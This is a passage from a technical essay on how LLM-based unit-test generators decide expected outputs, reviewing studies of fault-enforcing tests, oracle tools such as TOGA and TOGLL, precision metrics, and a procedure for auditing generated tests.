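With GPT-3.5-turbo and ten repaired versions, 70% to 83% of the tests were valid and correct, depending on the dataset. Recall, which counts an input as a miss if it produces no test, was 29% to 37%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 41% to 51%. An earlier method that writes programs and inputs directly from the description and takes an ordinary majority vote had an F1 score of 25% to 36% at its best settings. On the C++ programs, using input generators raised the share of correct tests from 47% to 70%.

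Those programs all contained bugs. When the suspect program is correct, every test that TrickCatcher produces is a false failure, because the expected output always contradicts the program. TrickCatcher produced such tests for 2.6 of every 100 inputs with two repaired versions and for 5.0 with ten, since each added version is another chance for a mistaken disagreement. With ten programs, the earlier method caused about 28 false failures per 100 inputs, but 26 of them came from invalid inputs and only 1.7 from wrong expected outputs, fewer than with TrickCatcher. Ignoring the suspect program's vote therefore makes most sense when there is already good reason to suspect a bug. For code that is probably correct, an ordinary majority vote on valid generated inputs may be safer, although Liu and colleagues did not test that combination on correct programs.

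## Repairing or discarding the tests that fail

TrickCatcher does not use the suspect program to determine the expected output, but most tools that write tests for working software rely on the program's current behavior. They run each new test on the current code and either discard any test that fails or have the model change it until it passes.

### The usual loop

Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds tests to the ones engineers have already written. A new test has to get through three filters:

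1. It must build.
2. It must pass on the present code five times in a row. This also removes flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others.
3. It must run code that no existing test runs, which programmers call adding coverage.

On two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% added coverage. About a quarter of the tests that built therefore failed at least once. Alshahwan and colleagues accept that such a test may have found a bug but think a wrong assertion is more likely, and their tool cannot distinguish the two. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), about half of the tests generated with newer models still failed on average, and the researchers also suspect wrong expected outputs.

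CoverAgent, an open-source tool modelled on TestGen-LLM, repeats the loop and tells the model not to write more tests like the ones that failed. *CoverUp* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) instead tries to repair failing tests by sending the model the error message and asking for a corrected test. One of the paper's examples includes the line `assert 13 == 11`, where 13 is what the code returned and 11 is what the test expected. The prompt doesn't mention that the code might be wrong, and the easiest way to make the test pass is to expect 13.

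When a test fails, the test itself is often wrong. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger give the example of a package that generates random personal data, including blood types. The model wrote blood group O with a zero, while the code uses the letter, so the test failed whenever that group came up, and changing the test was the right repair. CoverUp continues the dialogue with the model when a test fails or adds no coverage, and this produced nearly 40% of its successful tests.

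### What survives when the code has a bug

For example, a model might write three correct tests for the leap-year function that checks only divisibility by 4, expecting true for 2024, false for 2023 and false for 1900. The test for 1900 fails because the function returns true. A tool that discards failing tests removes the only one that checks the century rule, and with it the evidence of the bug. A tool that repairs failing tests passes this result to the model, which may change the expected output to true. The test will then fail when somebody fixes the function.

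Fault-revealing and invalid tests both fail on faulty code, so a tool that accepts only passing tests can accept only weak or fault-enforcing ones. A better model can't change this, because the restriction comes from the acceptance rule. If the code is correct, the rule removes only tests that a correct program would fail.

Even when the program has a bug, the filter works properly for most inputs, because the program still returns the right output for them and the filter therefore keeps correct expected outputs and drops wrong ones. It fails only on the inputs that expose the bug, where it drops every correct expected output and keeps those that match the faulty output. If a bug affects 5% of the inputs in a suite, the filter correctly sorts the tests for the other 95%, but those tests can't find the bug.

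For more than three years, the Morse code table in SymPy, a Python mathematics library, lacked the initial dot in its entry for the digit 1. When Mathews and Nagappan ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on a version with this error, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

The coverage filter doesn't make up for this loss, because a test can run a faulty line and still assert the faulty result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) reports that when models write tests from buggy code, coverage is a weak indicator of whether the tests will detect the bug. Requiring new coverage can also remove useful tests. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* that about half of the tests that find simulated bugs add no coverage.

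### Regression oracles in EvoSuite and Randoop

Older test generators also take their expected outputs from the code, but their makers say so. EvoSuite searches for inputs that cover as much of a Java class as possible, runs them and writes assertions about what the code did. It then inserts small faults into the class and keeps the assertions that detect them. Its makers present these assertions as "possible oracles" that a developer should compare with the intended behaviour.

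Randoop builds tests from random sequences of Java method calls and sorts them into two files, according to its manual (2024). One contains error-revealing tests, which show that the code breaks a general rule, such as that every object must equal itself. The other contains regression tests, which assert the values the code returned or the exceptions (error signals) it threw. The manual advises developers to fix the errors and rerun Randoop until the first file is empty, and only then to add the regression tests to the project.

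This procedure catches only bugs that break a general rule. A function that returns a + b + 1 instead of a + b breaks no such rule, so Randoop would record its wrong outputs as the expected values in regression tests. By default, Randoop also treats any exception as correct behaviour, because it has no information about which inputs a method is supposed to accept.

A language model predicts a function's output before the code is run, and it may base that prediction partly on the function's name or documentation. EvoSuite and Randoop make no such prediction. When the model's prediction disagrees with the code, that is evidence that one of them is wrong. The usual loop of repairing or discarding failing tests removes this evidence and leaves a suite whose expected outputs all agree with the code, much like EvoSuite's. But the tests may look like statements of what somebody intended, and nothing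 marks their expected outputs as copies of what the code returned.

A person could check the copied values by reviewing each generated test, as Harman and colleagues recommend. They estimate that the check may take only seconds. An experiment with EvoSuite casts doubt on this approach. In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2015), Fraser, Staats and colleagues gave 97 people Java classes with five inserted faults each. Some wrote tests by hand, and others started from EvoSuite's tests, whose assertions reflected the faulty code.

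In the first of two experiments, EvoSuite users testing a class for command-line options finished with an average of 8.5 tests that failed on the correct version of the class, compared with 1.2 for people who wrote tests by hand. The EvoSuite users' suites were about three times as large, but a larger share of their tests was also wrong (roughly 18% against 8%). The number of wrong tests didn't fall during the session. EvoSuite users also didn't find more faults, although correcting the assertions they already had would have exposed an average of three of the five faults.

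For another class, a configuration problem led EvoSuite to write tests that expected a Java error meaning "class not found", and none of the participants pointed this out. Most people in the first experiment were students, and engineers reviewing a few tests of their own code may do better. Meta's engineers accepted 73% of TestGen-LLM's suggestions, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the accepted assertions were correct.

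### Buggy student programs

Mathews and Nagappan ran an early test of this loop on code with bugs. They used 287 faulty Python programs that students had written for four assignments in an introductory course. Each program passed at least one of the course's tests and failed at least one. CoverAgent and CoverUp, both using GPT-4o, and GitHub Copilot each wrote a test suite from scratch for every program. At the time, Copilot neither ran nor filtered its tests. The researchers then ran each suite on the buggy program and on a reference implementation.

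| Tool | Fails buggy code, passes reference | Fails both | Passes both | Passes buggy code, fails reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 194 (67.6%) | 66 (23.0%) | 15 (5.2%) | 12 (4.2%) |
| CoverAgent | 470 rejected | 1,296 rejected | 116 (40.4%) | 171 (59.6%) |
| CoverUp | 400 rejected | 235 rejected | 29 (31.9%) | 62 (68.1%) |

The percentages are shares of the suites that each tool kept. Most of Copilot's suites revealed the bug, but CoverAgent and CoverUp kept none that did, because their design prevents it. Most of the suites those two tools kept would fail a correct program.

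Of the 635 attempts that CoverUp rejected, 63% would have revealed the bug and passed on the reference, so the model behind CoverAgent and CoverUp was able to write revealing tests. The rejection figures count attempts rather than programs, because a tool could try several times on the same program.

CoverUp's 68.1% applies only to the 91 programs for which it produced a suite (62 of 91). It produced none for the other 196. Of all 287 programs, 22% got a suite that enforced a bug, 10% got one that missed it, and 68% got none. CoverAgent kept a suite for every program, so its 59.6% applies to all 287.

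Counting whole suites also makes Copilot look better than counting single tests would. One fault-enforcing test is enough to put a CoverAgent suite in the last column, since all its other tests also pass on the buggy code. A Copilot suite that contains both a fault-enforcing test and a test that fails on the buggy code is counted in the "fails both" column. Up to 78 Copilot suites, or 27%, could therefore contain a fault-enforcing test, which is still less than half of CoverAgent's rate.

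The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the tools also differ in their prompts and possibly their models, and Mathews and Nagappan didn't run the same tool with its filter switched off. But we can estimate the effect by discarding the Copilot suites that fail on the buggy code. Of the 27 that remain, 12 (44%) fail on the reference code. Filtering alone would thus raise the share of fault-enforcing suites from 4% to 44% without adding any wrong tests. Repair, repeated attempts and different prompts may account for the rest of the gap.

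These results seem to contradict Alshahwan and colleagues' view that a failing test is usually wrong, but every program in this experiment had a bug. Copilot's suites failed 91% of the buggy programs and failed the reference 27% of the time. If those rates held in a project where 5% of functions had bugs, only about one failing suite in seven would come from a buggy function. Most failing suites would come from buggy functions only if more than 23% of the functions had bugs. This calculation is rough, because suites written from correct code would probably fail less often and professional programmers' bugs are often harder to expose. Still, it suggests that discarding failing tests makes more sense for mature code than for code that a person or model has just written.

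### Faults in pull requests

The study by Charoosaei and colleagues, which came up earlier as evidence about showing a model the code, is the most detailed account of what happens to such tests in real projects. The researchers treated the code after each of the 145 pull requests as the reference. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Insert small faults into the changed functions and their neighbours, for example by swapping an operator or altering a constant. This produced 60,780 faulty versions.
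2. Drop every fault that the project's own tests catch.
3. Keep a fault only if a model can write, within eight attempts, a test that passes on the reference and fails on the faulty version. This removes changes that make no observable difference.
4. Give Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the differences between them, and ask for a test that covers the changed lines.
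5. Let the model revise the test for up to six turns until it passes on the faulty code.

An ordinary tool would discard a test that still failed after the last turn. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests, and all the tests that revealed faults were among them. The table gives their results, with two rows of shares calculated from the published counts.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
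| Pairs of a fault and a test | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Fault-enforcing, among tests that pass on the faulty code | 21% | 11% | 29% |
| Fault-revealing, among tests that fail on the faulty code | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| Fault-enforcing tests that still enforce the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |

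The ordinary filter would keep only the tests that pass, and 11% to 29% of those expected the faulty behavior. The failing tests, which it would discard, were mostly invalid, but 11% to 14% of them revealed the fault even after six rounds of attempts to make them pass.

Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expect an exception, depending on the project. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reverses a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raises an error. The model wrote a test asserting that this call should fail. Even when all tests that expect exceptions are left out, fault-enforcing tests are still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

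To study persistence, the researchers followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests. After each pull request, they put the same fault into the updated code and ran the test with and without it. Almost all the tests that dropped out did so because someone had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven, all in pandas, began to detect their fault. In five of those, the fault had replaced the name of a dependency with an empty string, and later code crashed when trying to import the dependency.

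The persistence rates are high partly because of the method. Nobody in the simulation was looking for the bug or reviewing the tests, so a wrong assertion could change its result only if the surrounding code changed. The figures show that ordinary development rarely disturbs a fault-enforcing test, but they don't show how long a real bug would survive. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

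The researchers also let faults accumulate, up to 24 in one codebase. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults, and other faults almost never made a test fail. The researchers describe this setup as a deliberately harsh stress test, not a model of how real bugs accumulate.

The size of the main result depends heavily on the inserted faults. Many of the faults that tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic, and the third step kept only faults that a model could detect, so the fault-revealing share is probably too high for real bugs. Whether the fault-enforcing share is too high or too low is less clear. Charoosaei and colleagues tested only Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They suspect that more capable models might follow the faulty code even more closely, which fits the Java results of Zhao and colleagues.

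Each pair combines one inserted fault with one test, and a single pull request can supply hundreds of pairs that involve nearly the same code, so the 16,416 pairs are much less informative than the same number of independent tests. Resampling whole pull requests gives a 95% interval of 8.4% to 26.2% for SciPy's fault-enforcing share. The comparison between the two kinds of test is more reliable, because in each project fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones in most of the pull requests where the shares differed.

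### When the present code is a good standard

When there is already good reason to trust the code, repairing or discarding the tests that fail on it produces sound regression tests. GPT-4o got 10% of expected outputs wrong on HumanEval, and doing this with correct code would remove all of those errors without a specification. The work on CodeRM, a test generator, uses the same approach by repairing tests against a known correct solution.

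The clearest case is again refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. Harman and colleagues consider this the only situation in which it might be safe to add generated tests without review, provided that the programmer discards them afterwards.

Tests that stay in the project will fail even when somebody changes behaviour on purpose. Becker and colleagues took tests that passed on one version of Meta's code and ran them on the next change to it. Slightly under 1% of the tests that added coverage failed. At that rate a single test would rarely fail, but a suite of hundreds could interrupt programmers often.

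Evidence is mixed on whether tests with expected outputs copied from the code catch more later bugs than handwritten tests. In Fraser and colleagues' first experiment, EvoSuite users' tests for the command-line class detected 51% of newly inserted faults, compared with 38% for handwritten tests. For a class of rational numbers, EvoSuite users' tests detected 61% and handwritten tests 73%. The researchers point out that tests with uncorrected wrong assertions fail on the correct class, so they can't count towards detecting new faults. Copying outputs from faulty code can therefore make a suite worse at catching even bugs introduced later.

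### Keeping the failures

Meta has also tried keeping tests that fail. Becker and colleagues look for tests that fail on a proposed change but pass on the version before it, since such a test shows what the change altered. When a tool was used to write passing tests, 13,001 of its tests failed on a change, and only 29 of those (0.2%) passed on the earlier version. The researchers stopped collecting failures this way because it found so few of the tests they were looking for. The other 99.8% weren't necessarily wrong, because a test of a new feature or an old bug also fails on the earlier version.

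They did better by having a model infer what the change was meant to do and what could go wrong, then write tests for those risks. Of these tests, 6.4% passed on the earlier version but failed on the change. Automatic judges removed about 70% of the remaining review work. The team contacted 41 engineers about suspicious results, and eight confirmed a real bug. Four of those bugs would have caused serious failures.

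A success rate of 20% is far below the 80% that Harman and colleagues set as a target. The engineers still tolerated the false alarms because the team described the change in behaviour and asked whether they had intended it, rather than asking them to debug a test. Answering took a few minutes at most. The 20% is hard to apply elsewhere because the team had few cases and selected them before messaging the engineers, but other teams could easily ask the same kind of question.

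### What to do with a failing test

A failing test shows that the expected output and the code disagree, but it doesn't show which is right. That decision should rest on the specification, which may include a bug report or the description of a change.

| What the programmer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The test crashes before its assertion, for example because of a missing import | Fix the setup and leave the expected output alone |
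| The specification supports the code's output | Correct the expected output |
| The specification supports the expected output | Fix the code and keep the test |
| The specification supports a third output | Fix both |
| The specification rules out the input | Drop the test |
| The specification doesn't settle the question | Ask someone who knows the requirement, and write down the answer |

For the leap-year test, the rule about centuries supports the expected output of false for 1900, so the programmer should fix the function. For the blood types, the package's list of valid names supports the code, so the test should change. For `find_sum`, somebody has to say whether the extra 1 is intended.

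Running the failing test on an earlier version of the code can help when the specification lacks detail. If the test passes there and the change was described as only a refactoring, the code is more likely to be wrong than the test. If the change was meant to alter the behaviour being tested, the test may be out of date. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) traced failing tests back to the original program and found that models often wrote outdated tests of this kind, checking for the original behaviour even though they had been shown a changed version.

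An automatic tool can apply only part of this rule, because it often has no one to ask. It can still repair imports and other setup problems without changing the expected output. If an assertion fails, it is safer to put the test in a separate file for review, as Randoop does with its error-revealing tests. Showing the model the actual output and asking for a passing test is reasonable only when the code is already trusted.

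A fault-enforcing test passes when the tool first writes it, so the rule can't catch it. Somebody has to compare its expected output with the specification, as Charoosaei and colleagues recommend. If nobody does, the test will fail when a programmer later fixes the bug, and the programmer may think the fix is a new mistake. Noting beside each expected output whether it came from the specification or from running the code would make that failure much easier to interpret.

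## Measuring how often a test generator is wrong

A programmer who saves failing tests to review needs to know how many of them are worth reading. Published error rates often don't provide this number, because researchers divide by different totals and sometimes use inputs that nobody would have in practice. The best-studied example is TOGA, a Java tool that predates today's large language models and that later researchers re-examined.

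### How TOGA writes an oracle

In neural oracle generation, one tool supplies the test input and a neural network supplies the oracle. TOGA, which Dinella, Ryan and colleagues (2022), in *TOGA*, introduced, takes its inputs from EvoSuite and removes EvoSuite's own assertions. It sees the input, the method's signature and any documentation, but not the method's body. It then works in four steps:

1. A classifier decides whether the input should raise an exception. If so, TOGA writes a test that fails unless an exception occurs.
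2. Otherwise, TOGA lists assertions that suit the type of the result. For a whole number, it compares the result with the most common numbers in its training data and with values from the test input.
3. A second model scores the candidates, and TOGA keeps the best one.
4. If the best score is too low, TOGA leaves out the assertion. The test then fails only if the input raises an exception.

TOGA chooses each assertion from a list, which avoids malformed assertions but works only if the right one is on the list. In tests against assertions that developers had written, it picked the developer's assertion 96% of the time when that assertion was on the list and 69% overall.

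TOGA's classifier was 86% accurate at predicting whether a test should expect an exception. The other published figures imply that only about 15% of the tests expected one, so a program that never predicted an exception would have been almost as accurate, at about 85%. TOGA recognised 30% of the tests that did expect an exception.

Dinella and colleagues reported that TOGA found 57 of the 835 real bugs in Defects4J, including 30 that no other tool in the comparison found, with a false-alarm rate of 25%. For this experiment, they ran EvoSuite on the fixed version of each program and kept the tests that failed on the faulty version, so every input already exposed a bug and TOGA only had to add an oracle. With the correct oracles, the same inputs found 120 bugs.

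### What exposed the 57 bugs

Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, repeated the experiment and found the same 57 bugs. They then checked what had made each test fail. TOGA's assertions had exposed 14 bugs and its predicted exceptions 5. For the other 38, the input alone made the faulty program raise an exception, and a Java test fails on an unexpected exception even if it contains no assertion. (Dinella and colleagues had listed 39 bugs of this kind in a breakdown of their results.)

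For one bug in the library JXPath, for example, TOGA received three copies of the same EvoSuite input. It wrote a wrong assertion for the first, expecting 0 where the right answer was 1, and no assertion for the other two. Those two inputs crashed the faulty program and ran normally on the fixed one, so the experiment counted the bug as found by TOGA.

Hossain and colleagues also ran TOGA on 223,557 inputs from 25 Java projects. They assumed the latest stable release of each project was correct, so they counted any test that failed on it as wrong. A few of those failures could have been real bugs, but probably not enough to matter here. The error rate varies widely depending on the denominator. The second and fourth rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

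| What is counted | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions that TOGA wrote | 29,883 | 62,920 | 47% |
| Wrong assertions, among all inputs that needed an assertion | 29,883 | 202,475 | 15% |
| Inputs that should raise an exception, where TOGA expected none | 17,149 | 21,082 | 81% |
| All tests, whatever the oracle | 83,981 | 223,557 | 38% |

The second rate is low mainly because TOGA wrote no assertion for about half of those inputs. A generator can lower its error rate by writing fewer assertions, so a report should also state how often the generator wrote none.

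A test generator can lower its error rate by making weaker assertions. When TOGA compared a result with a specific value, it was wrong 74% of the time, and 93% of those wrong assertions expected 0 or 1. Its assertions that a result was simply not null were wrong 10% of the time, but such assertions catch few bugs.

To measure how many bugs the correct assertions could catch, Hossain and colleagues used mutation testing, in which a test "kills" a mutant (a program with a small inserted fault) by failing on it. Of 51,385 mutants, the test inputs alone killed 20,597, and EvoSuite's assertions killed another 9,814. TOGA's assertions killed only 105 that neither had killed, raising the total killed by 0.3%.

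That comparison is a little unfair to TOGA. EvoSuite copied its expected outputs from the correct code before the researchers inserted the faults. If the code had already been faulty, EvoSuite would have copied the faulty output. TOGA doesn't read the method's body, so it might have written the same assertion either way. TOGA had an advantage too, because the researchers first removed its wrong assertions by running them on the correct code, which someone looking for an unknown bug can't do. The figure of 105 therefore shows how little TOGA adds to a regression suite, but not how it would perform on code that is already faulty.

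### Inputs taken from the fixed program

In *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) objected to generating the test inputs from the fixed code. A fix often adds a branch, such as a check for an empty list. EvoSuite generates inputs to cover the code's branches, so running it on the fixed code will produce a test with an empty list, which may be the input that exposes the bug. Someone looking for the bug has only the faulty code, which lacks that branch.

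Liu and colleagues ran EvoSuite ten times on each version and averaged the results. TOGA found 104.2 bugs with inputs from the fixed programs and 64.4 with inputs from the faulty ones, so the unrealistic inputs from the fixed programs had inflated the count by 61.8%. Both figures are higher than the original 57, partly because the researchers corrected a script that threw out a whole test class whenever one of its tests failed to compile.

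They also compared TOGA with a simple alternative that runs EvoSuite's inputs without assertions and expects no exceptions. The table shows the averages with inputs from the faulty programs. Precision is the share of failing tests that reveal a bug.

| Oracle | Bugs found | Fault-revealing tests | Invalid tests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGA | 64.4 | 110.7 | 29,099.4 | 0.38% |
| Expect no exception | 44.4 | 73.5 | 9,415.9 | 0.77% |

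A programmer would have to read about 260 of TOGA's failing tests to find one that reveals a bug. A baseline that expects every test to run without an exception found 61% of the bugs that TOGA found, plus about five that TOGA missed, with twice the precision. TOGA found 20 more bugs in total than the baseline, but it produced almost 20,000 more invalid tests, or nearly 1,000 for each additional bug.

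Fault-revealing tests outnumber bugs because several tests can reveal the same bug. For example, creating a fraction from 105 with a maximum denominator of 105 triggers the same Defects4J bug as creating a fraction from −290 with a maximum of 542. Counting distinct bugs is more useful than counting tests because a generator that writes many similar tests can look more productive than it is.

### Why precision can be below 1%

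In the same experiment, TOGA's false-alarm rate was 22.1%. Both this rate and the precision of 0.38% are correct, but they have different denominators. In terms of the four classes of test, the formulas are:

- False-alarm rate = invalid / (invalid + weak)
- Precision = fault-revealing / (fault-revealing + invalid)

The false-alarm rate is calculated over tests that had no bug to reveal or did not reveal the one present, while precision is calculated over failing tests, which are the ones a programmer reads. The two measures differ most when bugs are rare.

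Suppose a generator writes 10,000 tests, and 20 of their inputs expose a bug. The generator predicts the right output for 15 of those 20, so those tests fail, but for the other five it predicts the same faulty output that the code produces, so they pass. The code is correct on the remaining 9,980 inputs, but the generator predicts a wrong output for 20% of them, which causes 1,996 false failures. Of the 2,011 failing tests, 15 reveal a bug, so precision is about 0.75%.

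Even if the generator gave the correct expected output for all 20 bug-exposing inputs, precision would rise only to about 1%. Lowering the error rate on correct code from 20% to 5% would raise precision to 2.9%. To reach the 80% target set by Harman and colleagues, the generator could cause only about four false failures in 9,980 tests, an error rate of 0.04%.

Precision therefore depends on the code as well as on the generator. In Prasad and colleagues' study of prompted tests, about 40% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were wrong, a higher rate than in this example. The published rates still imply a precision between 46% and 64%, because every program in the study had a bug and more than half of the inputs exposed it. The same model's precision would be far lower on a mature project where few functions have bugs.

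Even the 0.38% figure is probably an overestimate for ordinary use. Liu and colleagues generated tests only for the classes that each fix had changed. A programmer who doesn't know where the bug is would also have to test classes without one, which can only add false failures.

Neither formula includes fault-enforcing tests, so a generator that copies the code's behaviour could have a false-alarm rate near zero and still leave a suite full of wrong tests. Anyone who plans to keep the passing tests therefore needs to count the fault-enforcing ones separately.

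### Reading only the first few failures

Nobody is likely to read 29,000 failing tests. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest ranking the failing tests for each faulty program and counting how many bugs a programmer would find by reading only the first K. They call this measure Found@K. If the first fault-revealing test for a program is in fourth place, the bug counts towards Found@5 but not Found@3. (Their formula divides by the number of bugs, but the results they report are counts.)

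They rank a test higher if it fails differently from the other failing tests, for example by raising an exception that few others raise. They assume that tests with wrong expected outputs tend to fail in similar ways, while a real bug is more likely to cause an unusual failure. The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the number of tests someone must read per bug found, assuming they read K tests for each of the 835 programs.

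| K | TOGA, random order | No exception, random order | TOGA, ranked | Tests read per bug found, TOGA ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 55 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 29.6 | 85 |
| 5 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 36.3 | 115 |
| 10 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 | 184 |

A programmer who read every failing test would read about 450 tests for each bug found. With ranking, the programmer could find 70% of the same bugs with less than half the reading per bug. Ranking also changes which oracle looks better. In random order, an oracle that expects no exception found more bugs than TOGA when the programmer read one or three tests per program. When both sets of tests were ranked, TOGA found more bugs at every number of tests per program that was tried.

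Found@K suits a team with a fixed amount of time for review, but not automatic uses such as training rewards, where no one reads the failures and every wrong test affects the result.

### Comparing the text of assertions

An easier way to evaluate a generator is to compare its assertions with those that developers wrote, without running any code. Researchers often use exact match, which requires identical text, or BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short sequences of words two texts share.

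Textual similarity is a poor guide to whether an assertion is correct. For the `find_sum` function with its extra 1, the assertion `find_sum(1, 2) == 3` reveals the bug, but changing one character gives `find_sum(1, 2) == 4`, which requires the wrong result. Equivalent assertions can also have very different text. *Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Neural Test Oracle Generation* (Shin, Hemmati and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a developer wrote `assertNull` with an error message and GPT-3.5 wrote `assertEquals(null, in)`. Both check that `in` is null, but the BLEU score was only 0.21.

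One study compared seven measures of textual similarity with line coverage and mutation score, using TOGA, GPT-3.5 and two older generators on 13 Java projects. The strongest correlation, between BLEU and mutation score, had an absolute value of about 0.40. Correlations for exact match were below 0.10 and not statistically significant. Most of the correlations were weak but statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports no significant correlation.

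The experiment excluded tests with wrong expected outputs, which is a serious limitation for our purposes. Mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the original program, so the researchers removed every generated test that failed. The remaining assertions also changed coverage and mutation score very little in most projects, so there was little variation for any measure to track. The results show that similar text is weak evidence of a strong test, but examples like `find_sum` are better evidence against using it to judge correctness.

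Shin and colleagues also read 104 generated assertions. Of these, 36 were identical to the developer's, 37 were worded differently but did the same or a similar check, and only one looked similar but checked something different. In this sample, counting only exact matches would have missed about half of the good assertions.

### A language model in place of TOGA

Hossain and Dwyer (2024), in *TOGLL*, replaced TOGA's classifier and ranker with a small language model that writes the oracle directly. They fine-tuned a model with 110 million parameters on EvoSuite's tests for 110 Java projects, then evaluated it on the 25 projects used earlier to show TOGA's weaknesses. The share of wrong assertions fell from 47% to 25%, and the error rate for exceptions fell from 81% to 7%. Most of TOGLL's assertions were correct, but only 9.5% exactly matched EvoSuite's, which is another reason not to rely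 on exact match.

TOGLL's assertions were also stronger. They killed 1,023 mutants that EvoSuite's assertions missed, compared with 105 for TOGA's, although TOGLL also had many more correct tests.

These results show that TOGLL is good at predicting what correct code does, but not that it can find existing bugs. It was trained on expected outputs that EvoSuite recorded by running code, and its prompt includes the method's body. The researchers scored its tests by whether they passed on the current release, and in the mutation experiment they inserted faults only after the model had written its assertions. These experiments don't test whether the model would copy a bug already in its prompt, as other models often do.

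Hossain and Dwyer report that TOGLL's oracles found 64 bugs in Defects4J and TOGA's found 31, not counting bugs found by tests without an explicit oracle. But they reused TOGA's inputs, which came from the fixed programs and were known to expose a bug. If the method bodies in the prompts also came from the fixed programs, the model was given correct code.

The way they divide the credit is also doubtful, because an input can raise an unexpected exception before the test reaches its assertion. TOGLL added an assertion to 97% of the inputs that needed one, so the inputs alone may have exposed some of the 37 bugs credited to its assertions. The same problem may explain why TOGA's oracles get credit for 31 bugs here but only 19 in the earlier study. The increase in bugs found by predicted exceptions, from 5 to 27, is more convincing because a test that expects an exception can't get credit in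 this way.

### Tests written after the models' training

Defects4J has been public since 2014, so its bugs, fixes and tests may be in a language model's training data. A model that has memorized the developer's assertion can reproduce it without working out the expected output, which would make the generator look more accurate than it will be on new code.

Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, avoided this problem by collecting 13,866 assertions that developers had added to 135 Java projects since September 2024. The models they tested had been trained on earlier data. They removed each assertion and asked ten open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to write a replacement. The best model's answer contained the developer's assertion, or was contained in it, about 30% of the time. This comparison also relies on matching text, so it probably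 underestimates how many answers were correct.

The more widely quoted result is the generated assertions' average mutation score of 43%, compared with 45% for the developers' own assertions and 19% for tests with no assertions. But this part of the study covers only one model, Qwen2.5 32B, and 79 assertions from four projects.

| Project | No assertions | Generated assertions | Developers' assertions |
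|---|---|---|---|
| twilio-java | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| liqp | 7% | 38% | 42% |
| nfe | 45% | 79% | 61% |
| ladybug | 19% | 41% | 52% |

The near tie depends on a single project. Without nfe, the averages are 31% for the generated assertions and 40% for the developers'.

The scores also leave out the model's mistakes. Of the 79 assertions, 32 didn't compile and 8 failed, and the researchers discarded all of these before measuring the mutation score. They read the 47 that compiled and found that the 8 that failed were all wrong and the 39 that passed were all correct. About half of the 79 assertions were usable. Among those that compiled, 17% were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% if we treat them as independent.

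The new dataset removes one likely source of inflated results, but it doesn't show how large the inflation was, because the researchers didn't run the same models on an older benchmark. Most of the projects also existed before the cut-off date, so a model may have seen the surrounding code even if the tests were new.

### How to audit a batch of tests

Developers can judge how far to trust a test generator by measuring how often it is wrong on a sample of tasks like those they will use it for. This requires faulty programs and a reference implementation for each one. Ideally, the faults are real mistakes made by the kind of people or models that will write the code, and the tasks are newer than the generator's training data.

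1. Generate the tests under realistic conditions. Use the prompt, model and settings that you plan to use, and never give the generator the reference or anything derived from it.
2. Keep a record of everything the generator produces, including tests that don't compile and cases where it writes no assertion. Remove exact duplicates.
3. Run each test several times on both the faulty program and the reference, and set aside any test whose result varies.
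4. Sort the rest into fault-revealing, fault-enforcing, weak and invalid tests.
5. Run the inputs again without their assertions. Bugs that still cause a failure are ones that the generator's expected outputs weren't needed to find.
6. Read a random sample of the tests that fail on the reference and compare them with the specification. The expected output may be wrong, but the input may also be invalid, the specification may allow more than one answer, or the reference may have a bug. Read some of the passing tests too, since a mistake in the reference can make a wrong test look correct.
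7. Correct the classes where necessary, and report the error rates together with the counts behind them.

For example, suppose that an audit covers 100 faulty programs with five tests each. The 500 tests turn out to be 60 fault-revealing, 25 fault-enforcing, 340 weak and 75 invalid. The wrong tests are spread over 45 suites, and 35 of the faulty programs pass every test in their suite. (These numbers are invented.)

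| Question | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a test fail correct code? | (25 + 75) / 500 | 20% | at least 17% to 24% |
| How often does a suite fail a correct program? | 45 / 100 | 45% | 36% to 55% |
| How often does a faulty program pass its suite? | 35 / 100 | 35% | 26% to 45% |

The first two rows measure false failures and the third measures false passes. A person reading individual tests needs the rate per test, while a person using a suite to accept or reject whole programs needs the rates per suite.

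The interval in the first row is probably too narrow, because it treats the 500 tests as independent, but wrong outputs tend to cluster in certain tasks. A better method is to draw 100 tasks at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, recalculate the rate, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates is the interval. Charoosaei and colleagues resampled whole pull requests for the same reason.

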